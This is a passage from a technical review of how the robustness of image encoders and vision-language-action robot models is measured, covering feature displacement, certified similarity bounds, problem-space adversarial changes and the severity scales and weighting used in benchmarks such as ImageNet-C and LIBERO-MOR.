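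Accuracy on the altered pictures falls roughly linearly as the radius rises. Liu and colleagues fitted a line using half of the pictures and predicted accuracy on the other half with low error. Part of the relationship may come from ambiguous pictures, which could be both easy to displace and hard to classify even without a perturbation.

Perturbations with equal radii can still reduce accuracy by different amounts. For the CLIP encoder, the radius under defocus blur is 1.3 times the radius under JPEG compression, but the loss in ImageNet accuracy is 2.5 times as large (8.3 points versus 3.3). Liu and colleagues write that defocus blur causes both the largest radius and the largest loss for this model, but in their own results glass blur has a smaller radius and reduces accuracy by 9.4 points. One reason for these differences is that the radius depends on the most extreme versions of each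 picture, while accuracy is averaged over all versions.

### Similarity and diagnosis in chest X-rays

In *Cracks in Embeddings* (November 2026), Mansur, Yadav and Mishra tested the link between displacement and performance in medical images. They compared four frozen encoders for chest X-rays, each with a small trainable network and a linear classifier for 14 disease labels. They altered the images with noise, brightness and contrast changes, and two attacks. For each alteration, they measured the AUROC (the AUC from the brain-scan section), where 0.5 is chance, and the cosine similarity between the original and altered vectors.

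Noise affected I-JEPA, the one encoder trained on everyday photographs, as expected. At the highest noise level, similarity fell to 0.33 and AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.54. The three medical encoders lost almost no AUROC.

Brightness and contrast gave a stranger result. Similarity was often lowest at what Mansur and colleagues call the mildest setting, falling to 0.39 for one encoder and 0.41 for another, while AUROC kept dropping up to the fourth and last level. Their severity levels explain much of the puzzle. They multiply brightness or contrast by a factor, and a factor below 1 is also a change:

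| Level | Brightness factor | Size of change | Contrast factor | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.3-fold | 0.2 | 5-fold |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.7-fold | 0.4 | 2.5-fold |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.6-fold | 1.8 | 1.8-fold |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.2-fold | 2.5 | 2.5-fold |

The changes at level 1 are the largest when measured as ratios, so the low similarity there is unsurprising. The further drop in AUROC is probably due to lost detail. Multiplying the brightness by 2.2 turns many light grey areas pure white if the program cuts values off at the maximum, as most do, whereas darkening an image to 30% keeps nearly all of its detail. Brightening would then destroy more of the evidence for a diagnosis, even though darkening would move the vector further.

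The study is weak evidence about the size of these effects. Even on clean images, the classifiers do little better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.65, so their performance has little room to fall. The main comparison uses only 1,000 test images. One encoder's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.64 under heavy noise, which Mansur and colleagues attribute to chance.

Another limit of similarity as a measure is that a network trained directly to increase it can do so without improving the diagnosis. To attempt a repair, they retrained the small network after each encoder on clean and altered images, adding a loss term that rewarded similar outputs for the two. Similarity rose above 0.97 in nearly every case. I-JEPA's average AUROC on the altered images improved from 0.58 to 0.68, but the AUROC of RadJEPA, a medical encoder, stayed at 0.53 under the strongest brightening.

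### A guaranteed similarity

Measured displacements cover only the images and changes that a tester has tried. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, prove a limit for every pixel change up to a given L2 size. Their method, from January 2026, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, encodes each noisy copy and averages the vectors. The guarantee depends on a score S for the original image:

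S = ½ · (1 + average cosine similarity between noisy and original features).

For any pixel change of L2 size ε or less, the cosine similarity between the averaged vector of the changed image and the ordinary vector of the original is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the noisy copies have an average similarity of 0.8 with the original, S is 0.9. With σ = 0.5, the guaranteed similarity is about 0.57 for a pixel change of size 0.25, and it stays above 0.5 up to a size of about 0.30.

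Noise changes the features of standard encoders too much for the guarantee to be strong. Xia and colleagues therefore add a small network before the encoder to remove noise and another after it to correct the features. With both networks, the average size of change that keeps similarity above 0.5 rises from 0.101 to 0.455 for CLIP with σ = 0.5.

These sizes are tiny for a geometric change. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-pixel colour image, is about a third of one colour level per value. Shifting a black disc half as wide as the image by one pixel gives an L2 change of about 26, some 50 times larger. The theorem still applies if the rotation is small enough, or the picture plain enough, to stay within the limit, but it does not cover ordinary rotations of detailed images. A natural alternative would be to average over random angles instead of noise, but the proof would have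 to deal with interpolation, which already complicates the guarantees for predicted labels that are stated in degrees.

A guaranteed similarity of 0.5 also doesn't guarantee the label. Xia and colleagues derive the similarity needed when a model picks the text whose vector is closest to the image's:

γ = √( 1 − (a − b)² / (2(1 − ρ)) ).

Here a is the image's similarity to the winning text, b is its similarity to the runner-up, and ρ is the similarity between the two texts. With invented but plausible values of a = 0.30, b = 0.20 and ρ = 0.6, γ is 0.994, so the image vector can turn by only about 6 degrees before the winner might change. A similarity of 0.5, by comparison, allows a turn of 60 degrees.

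The guarantee is conservative, so the features are usually more stable than it implies. How much more stable they appear depends on the attack used to test them. Xia and colleagues attacked the protected CLIP encoder with pixel changes of L2 norm 8, aiming to push similarity below 0.5. Under PGD, 79.8% of the images stayed above 0.5, but only 5.4% did under APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. Measurements of worst-case displacement therefore have the same weakness as those of worst-case accuracy, since a weak attack makes the encoder look stable.

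### Comparisons within and across layers

A tester can measure displacement at any layer of a network, but the layers have different scales. From first to last, the three ConvNeXt layers that Krey and colleagues use produce 331,776, 165,888 and 82,944 numbers per image. If every number had a variance of 1, the feature vectors would have typical lengths of 576, 407 and 288. A displacement of 28.8 would then be 5% of the typical length at the first layer and 10% at the last.

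In May 2026, Krey and colleagues ran into a related problem when they turned features from different layers back into images. Each layer has its own decoder, and the decoders differ in how well they reconstruct unaltered features and in how sensitive they are to errors. Krey and colleagues conclude that comparing absolute scores across layers can mislead, and that comparing methods within a layer is more informative. They therefore base their claim that simple linear maps work better at deeper layers on the gap between linear and nonlinear maps at each layer. Both maps at a given layer use the same decoder, so the decoder's basic error largely cancels out.

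This is good advice for ranking methods at one layer. Comparing the gaps across layers is less reliable, because subtraction removes a fixed error but not a difference in sensitivity. If one layer's decoder doubles every error and another's doesn't, the same difference between two maps produces a gap twice as large at the layer with the doubling decoder. Comparing the quantum hybrid's leads on the brain scans has the same weakness.

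Changes to a network's inner features can also be specific to that network. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that pixel changes made to fool one image classifier can fool others, but changes to inner features showed almost no such transfer.

### Whether any image has the changed vector

A rotated image always has a feature vector, but a feature vector that has been changed directly may not match any image. Malware researchers have formalized this problem because they cannot simply turn a list of program features back into a working program. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call it the inverse feature-mapping problem. They describe the encoder as a function φ that maps each real object z to a feature vector x = φ(z). This function usually has no inverse, because several objects can share one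 vector and some vectors match no object.

ResNet-18's features, for example, are averages of ReLU outputs, so they cannot be negative before standardisation. An FGSM step that pushes a feature below zero on that scale creates a vector that no scan can have.

Many small feature changes can probably be produced by changing the image's pixels. An image has 150,528 pixel values but only 512 features. If small pixel changes can alter each feature independently of the others, then some pixel change will produce any sufficiently small feature change, as long as the pixel values can stay within their allowed range. But the resulting image would probably be the original scan with a faint pattern added, not a tilted scan, and a hospital scanner might never produce it.

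Pierazzi and colleagues therefore put four constraints on real objects. A tester could apply them to a scan as follows:

- The change must be an available one, such as a rotation of up to 10 degrees.
- The meaning must stay the same, so the correct diagnosis cannot change.
- The result must be plausible to a person, here a radiologist.
- The change must survive preprocessing. Cropping the image to the brain, for example, would undo much of an earlier shift.

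A valid change chosen to produce a feature perturbation δ usually alters other features as well. Pierazzi and colleagues write the resulting vector as x + δ + η, where η represents these side effects. In the 512-feature example, let δ be the FGSM step, which has length 2.26. Suppose the closest available rotation moves the vector by the same distance, but in a direction whose cosine similarity with δ is only 0.1. Then η has a length of about 3.0, which is greater than that of the intended change.

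They prove two theorems about when a harmful feature change implies a harmful real one. The first gives a necessary condition. A valid change to the object can cause the error only if some allowed change to the features can do so too. Therefore, if a feature budget includes every displacement that the permitted rotations can cause, a classifier that withstands the whole budget also withstands those rotations.

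The inference requires proof that no feature change within the budget is harmful, and a failed attack does not prove this. The budget may also have to be very large. If the rotations change some feature by 0.8, an L∞ budget must be at least 0.8 to cover them. An FGSM attack with that budget could move the feature vector by 18.1, or 80% of its typical length, which few classifiers would withstand.

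The second theorem gives a sufficient condition for the opposite inference. A harmful feature change implies a harmful real change if each allowed feature perturbation can be produced exactly by some valid change to the object. Rotations and shifts fail this condition because their three parameters cannot reach every point in a 512-dimensional box. A classifier that fails under FGSM on its features may therefore still withstand every permitted rotation.

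### Training on changes that no object has

A feature change that corresponds to no real object might still be useful for training. In the introduction to *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) point out that side effects leave a gap between robustness gained in feature space and robustness to real programs. Their detector narrows this gap by accounting for side effects during training.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on text, network traffic and malware. For text, the unrealistic changes were misspelled words and the realistic ones were synonyms. For network traffic, the unrealistic changes came from PGD and broke the rules that connect the features, such as the relation between the number of packets and the total bytes. The realistic changes obeyed these rules.

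The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack, then the average cosine similarity between the unrealistic and realistic changes. The last column shows the size of each kind of change, in that order, divided by the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class.

| Data | Standard training | Trained on unrealistic changes | Trained on realistic changes | Cosine | Relative sizes |
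|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% | 0.89 | 0.90, 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% | 0.92 | 0.78, 0.80 |
| Neris traffic | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.12, 0.49 |
| Rbot traffic | 84.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.97 | 0.06, 0.09 |
| Virut traffic | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.13, 0.54 |

For network traffic, training on unrealistic changes worked as well as training on realistic ones. For the two text data sets, it closed only about a quarter to a third of the gap, and generating up to four times as many misspelled examples did not help. For malware, it gave little or no protection.

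Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that unrealistic examples help when they move the features in about the same direction and about as far as realistic ones. This fits the malware case, where the unrealistic changes had different directions and were much smaller. It doesn't explain the difference between text and traffic. Realistic and unrealistic text changes were close in size, but the protection was partial. For the Neris and Virut traffic, the realistic changes were about four times as large as the unrealistic ones, yet the protection was complete.

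Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the synonym examples were spread over a wider area of feature space than the misspelled ones, which may matter more. The cosines come from different spaces. For text, they measure them in the model's last hidden layer, where most successful attacks probably point towards the other class, so a cosine of 0.9 may be much easier to reach there than between changes to traffic features.

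Comparing feature displacement with the distance to another class would still add useful information. For a brain scan, the tester would divide the displacement by the distance to the nearest correctly classified scan with another diagnosis. This ratio would not change if the encoder multiplied all its features by ten, and it would show whether the displacement caused by a rotation is small or large relative to the distance to another class.

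There is also less reason to train on unrealistic changes with images. In the three tasks that Dyrmishi and colleagues studied, a realistic example took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate as an unrealistic one. But computing the vector of a realistic rotated scan takes only one rotation and one pass through the encoder, so a hospital concerned about tilted heads can train the downstream classifier directly on the vectors of tilted scans.

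## A robot benchmark with perturbations at several pipeline stages

The perturbations discussed so far change an image or its feature vector. A robot can also receive a garbled instruction, misjudge the position of its own arm or carry out a command too late, and no distance between images or vectors measures all of these. Robot benchmarks therefore often number the strengths of each perturbation from mild to strong and average the results over all types. These numbers only order the settings within one type, so they aren't a common scale across types.

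### Level 3 of blur and level 3 of fog

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) made numbered severity levels standard with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels each. A level is a setting of the program that makes the corruption, such as the width of a blur.

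*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each level changes a photograph. A stronger change gives a lower PSNR but higher values in the other two columns.

| Corruption | Level | PSNR | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 3 | 22.2 dB | 0.017 | 0.428 |
| Fog | 3 | 12.3 dB | 0.193 | 0.311 |
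| Elastic warp | 2 | 12.8 dB | 0.137 | 0.511 |
| Elastic warp | 3 | 18.7 dB | 0.036 | 0.207 |

Level 3 fog changes the image much more than level 3 blur by PSNR and SSIM, but less by LPIPS. The 10 dB gap in PSNR means that fog's mean squared change in pixel values is roughly ten times as large. A higher level of the same corruption is also not always a larger change. For example, level 3 of the elastic warp is milder than level 2 on all three measures.

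Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for difficulty by dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, which dates from 2012. The corruption error of a model on corruption c is

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five levels of c and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The overall score, mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, in percent, and lower is better.

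Dividing by AlexNet's error rate corrects for differences in average difficulty between corruptions. ResNet-50's error rate is about 54% under fog and 55% under elastic warps, but AlexNet's is 81.9% under fog and only 64.6% under warps. ResNet-50 therefore has a corruption error of 66 for fog and 85 for warps, so it improves on AlexNet much more under fog. UAR instead uses a specialised defence as its standard of comparison.

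The division does not align the individual levels, because the formula adds up the five errors first. It barely changes the comparison between defocus blur and fog, since AlexNet's average errors on them are 82.0% and 81.9%.

Dividing by AlexNet's error also implicitly weights the corruption types. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels), so cutting a model's error by one percentage point improves its mCE about 1.6 times as much under brightness changes as under impulse noise. A different baseline would give different weights.

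A model with few errors on clean images starts with an advantage, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative score, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images (an mCE of 76.7 against 100), but its error rate rises slightly more from its clean level (a relative mCE of 105.0).

### Disturbing a robot at five stages

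*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It uses 40 simulated tasks from an existing benchmark, LIBERO, such as putting a bowl on a plate. It applies 22 types of perturbation, each at three numbered levels, across five stages of the system.

| Stage | Types of perturbation | Example of levels 1, 2 and 3 |
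|---|---|---|
| Vision | Noise, motion blur, defocus blur, compression, brightness, shadow, splash, occlusion, camera shake, camera shift | Occlusion of 10%, 20% or 40% of the image |
| Language | Paraphrase, ambiguous instruction, distracting instruction, typing errors | Errors in 3%, 10% or 24% of characters |
| Proprioception (the robot's readings of its own position) | Joint noise, gripper-position noise, missing readings | Gripper noise of 1, 3 or 5 cm, plus 5, 10 or 15 degrees |
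| Action | Noise, delay, dropped commands | Delay of 1, 3 or 5 steps |
| Environment | Changed mass and friction, extra objects | 1, 3 or 5 extra objects |

Chen, Li and colleagues describe the severity scales as "family-specific", meaning that each type has its own parameters. A delay of 3 steps and an occlusion of 20% are both level 2, but they have only the level number in common. For missing readings, the method of replacing them also changes between levels. At level 1, the simulator drops 10% of the readings and repeats the previous value. At levels 2 and 3, it drops 50% and 100% respectively and substitutes zero.

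Other benchmarks set perturbation strengths differently. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) calibrates by difficulty, sorting perturbed versions of the LIBERO tasks into five levels according to the accuracy of four models. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tests models that estimate one quantity from several sensors. It standardises every sensor channel and limits most faults to three standard deviations. That is reasonable when every input is a sensor reading, but the same limit can't be applied to a robot's instructions because they have no standard deviation.

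*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expresses noise at each stage as a percentage of the largest allowed value. This gives every stage a unitless scale, but 5% of the range of a motor command need not be as harmful as 5% of the range of a pixel. Even within one stage, a larger perturbation can do less harm. For the model π0, adding a constant 0.03 to every motor command cut success from 96.0% to 23.0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 cut it only to 31.4%. A constant offset probably does more harm for its size because it pushes the arm the same way at every step.

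### The score relative to clean success

Chen, Li and colleagues tested seven models. Each made 200 clean attempts, five per task, and 13,200 perturbed ones with the same tasks, starting states and criteria for success. RR, the relative score, is

RR = perturbed success rate / clean success rate.

Suppose robot A succeeds in 90% of clean attempts and 54% of perturbed ones, while robot B succeeds in 60% and 36%. Both have an RR of 60%. Robot A's success rate falls by 36 percentage points and robot B's by only 24, but robot A still completes 50% more tasks than robot B under perturbation.

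*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), which predates LIBERO-MOR, reports the ratio as "relative performance under corruption" but ranks models by their absolute performance on corrupted images. Brandt and colleagues also report both relative and absolute scores, since an accurate model can lose much of its performance when perturbed, and a model that loses little can have been inaccurate from the start.

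All figures in the next table are percentages, and the last five columns give the success rate under perturbations at each stage.

| Model | Clean | Perturbed | RR | Vision | Language | Proprioception | Action | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 67.6 | 76.4 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 53.2 | 49.7 | 62.8 | 75.1 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 73.8 |
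| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 57.1 | 55.0 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 43.8 | 39.8 | 52.4 | 64.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 52.6 | 47.6 | 45.4 | 41.7 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 50.2 | 31.2 | 46.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 54.9 |

The comparison between AVA-VLA and UniVLA depends on the choice of score. Their RRs differ by only 2 points, but AVA-VLA's success rate under perturbation is 10 points higher. If the score were the number of points lost, UniVLA would rank higher, because it loses 39.3 points while AVA-VLA loses 45.3.

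Small differences in RR can depend on the outcomes of a few clean attempts. TBD-VLA's RR is 0.2 points higher than CogACT's, but one more success in TBD-VLA's 200 clean attempts would have lowered its RR to 62.0%, below CogACT's.

Averaged over the seven models, RR is 73.8% for the environment, 60.8% for action, 56.4% for language, 55.4% for vision and 54.0% for proprioception. These figures depend on the chosen perturbations as much as on the stages. Guo and colleagues, who also used LIBERO tasks, found action to be the most fragile stage. Their action tests include the constant offset that was so harmful to π0, which is absent from LIBERO-MOR's action tests.

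### A loss at almost every setting

Even the mildest perturbations, at level 1, cause large losses. JPEG compression at quality 90, which people can barely see, lowers π0.5's success rate from 97.0% to 74.5%. Most other level 1 perturbations lower it to between 65% and 76%, regardless of the pipeline stage at which they occur. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 92.5% of the time without perturbations but never more than 70.0% at level 1. In tests by Guo and colleagues, by contrast, motion blur lowered π0's success rate only from 96.0% to 93.7%.

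The results for extra objects are also puzzling, because π0.5's success rate rises from 75.5% with one extra object to 82.0% with three and 93.0% with five. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that reversals like this can come from small samples, particular tasks or lucky side effects. With 200 attempts per level, a rise of 17.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

This may be because the clean and perturbed runs differ in something besides the perturbation, and that difference lowers most models' scores by about 20 points. If so, RR understates every model's robustness, and comparisons between perturbations are more trustworthy than the overall scores. Running the perturbed set-up with every perturbation strength set to zero would test this.

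### From overall scores to severity curves

Chen, Li and colleagues recommend reporting results in a fixed order, starting with clean and perturbed success so that readers can see the absolute loss. For example, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both have 95.0% clean success but differ by almost 8 points under perturbation. RR comes next, with the clean success rate used to calculate it, because the ratio alone cannot distinguish robot A from robot B.

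Profiles by stage and by type then show where the losses occur. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under language perturbations is 45.4%. Almost all of the weakness comes from one of the four types, distracting instructions, which add irrelevant clauses to the request and reduce its RR to 0.4%. Its RR for the other three types is 64% to 67%. An engineer who saw only the stage average might work on typing errors instead of distracting instructions.

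The last step is to plot success rate against severity, which shows whether a model fails at once or gradually. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 0.5% of attempts with a single distracting clause. Under motion blur, π0.5's success rate falls from 65.0% at level 1 to 34.5% and then 0.5%, while TBD-VLA's stays between 64.5% and 66.5%. The slopes of the blur and delay curves cannot be compared because the steps between levels differ in size.

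### Whether other weights change the ranking

The overall score weights all 22 types equally, so vision, with ten types, has 45% of the weight, and the environment, with two, has 9%. The following scores, calculated from the results by stage, give each of the five stages equal weight instead.

| Model | Perturbed success, equal types | Perturbed success, equal stages | RR, equal types | RR, equal stages |
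|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.7% | 66.3% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| TBD-VLA | 59.5% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| CogACT | 58.3% | 60.1% | 62.1% | 63.9% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 57.4% | 58.7% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| AVA-VLA | 49.7% | 50.4% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48.6% | 50.2% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| UniVLA | 39.7% | 44.2% | 50.2% | 56.0% |

The order by perturbed success stays the same, but in the order by RR, UniVLA moves from last place to fifth and CogACT overtakes TBD-VLA. UniVLA gains the most because vision, by far its weakest stage, now counts for less than half as much.

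Changing the weights can also change which model ranks first. TBD-VLA beats π0.5 on perturbed success if vision has more than about 68% of the weight and the other types share the rest equally. A much smaller change is enough if only motion blur gains weight. Averaged over the three levels of motion blur, TBD-VLA succeeds in 65.5% of attempts and π0.5 in 33.3%, so TBD-VLA ranks first if the weight of motion blur rises from 4.5% to just over 13% and the other weights shrink in proportion. A robot with a fast-moving camera could easily encounter blur that often.

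When types are weighted equally, the overall score also depends on how the designers divide perturbations into types. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) warns that a benchmark becomes unbalanced when robustness to one corruption largely implies robustness to another, and proposes adding only corruptions that do not overlap with those already present. In LIBERO-MOR, motion blur and defocus blur are separate types, and π0.5 has an RR of 34% under both. Counting them as one type would widen π0.5's lead over TBD-VLA from 3.2 points to almost 5.

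*How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026), a study of ratings for positioning and timing systems, uses a more systematic check. It draws many random sets of weights and counts how often the top-rated system changes, treating equal weights only as a reference point. The same check would show whether π0.5 leads in LIBERO-MOR under most weights or only under a narrow range of them.

### Equal weights or weights from use

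Chen, Li and colleagues defend equal weights as transparent and reproducible. Anyone can calculate the same score without having to estimate, for example, how often a camera gets splashed. A fixed rule also makes it harder for developers to choose weights that favour their own model. The researchers acknowledge that a site with frequent communication delays may need a different profile from one with poor visibility, and they publish the separate results so that readers can examine the conditions relevant to them.

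Weighting each condition by how often it occurs in use makes the weighted average an estimate of how often the robot will succeed. Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur at their real-world frequencies, although their mCE gives all 15 corruption errors equal weight. Taking the weights from operating conditions would complement Theau and Ducoffe's use of flight conditions to set rotation limits.

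*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) does this for language models that call outside software. Its test program draws faults at random, with probabilities that match their frequencies in a collection of recorded faults. This requires good records, and even here the probabilities exclude faults whose kind or persistence was uncertain. A new robot may have no such records, and frequencies from one factory may not apply to another.

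Weights based on use should also include attempts without perturbations. CogACT beats AVA-VLA by 8.7 points under perturbation but trails it by 1 point on clean attempts, so AVA-VLA has the higher expected success rate if fewer than about 10% of attempts are perturbed. That threshold is uncertain because the clean gap is only two attempts out of 200. A score based only on perturbed attempts would omit this trade-off.

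Frequencies also do not measure how serious a failure is. A rare fault that makes a robot drop a glass may matter less than an equally rare one that makes it hit a person, so an operator concerned with safety would also weight failures by their consequences.

The severity levels also need weights. π0.5 succeeds more often than TBD-VLA with delays of 1 and 3 steps, by 7.5 and 8.5 points respectively, but TBD-VLA leads by 42.5% to 35.0% with a delay of 5 steps. An operator choosing between them therefore needs to know how long delays last as well as how common they are.
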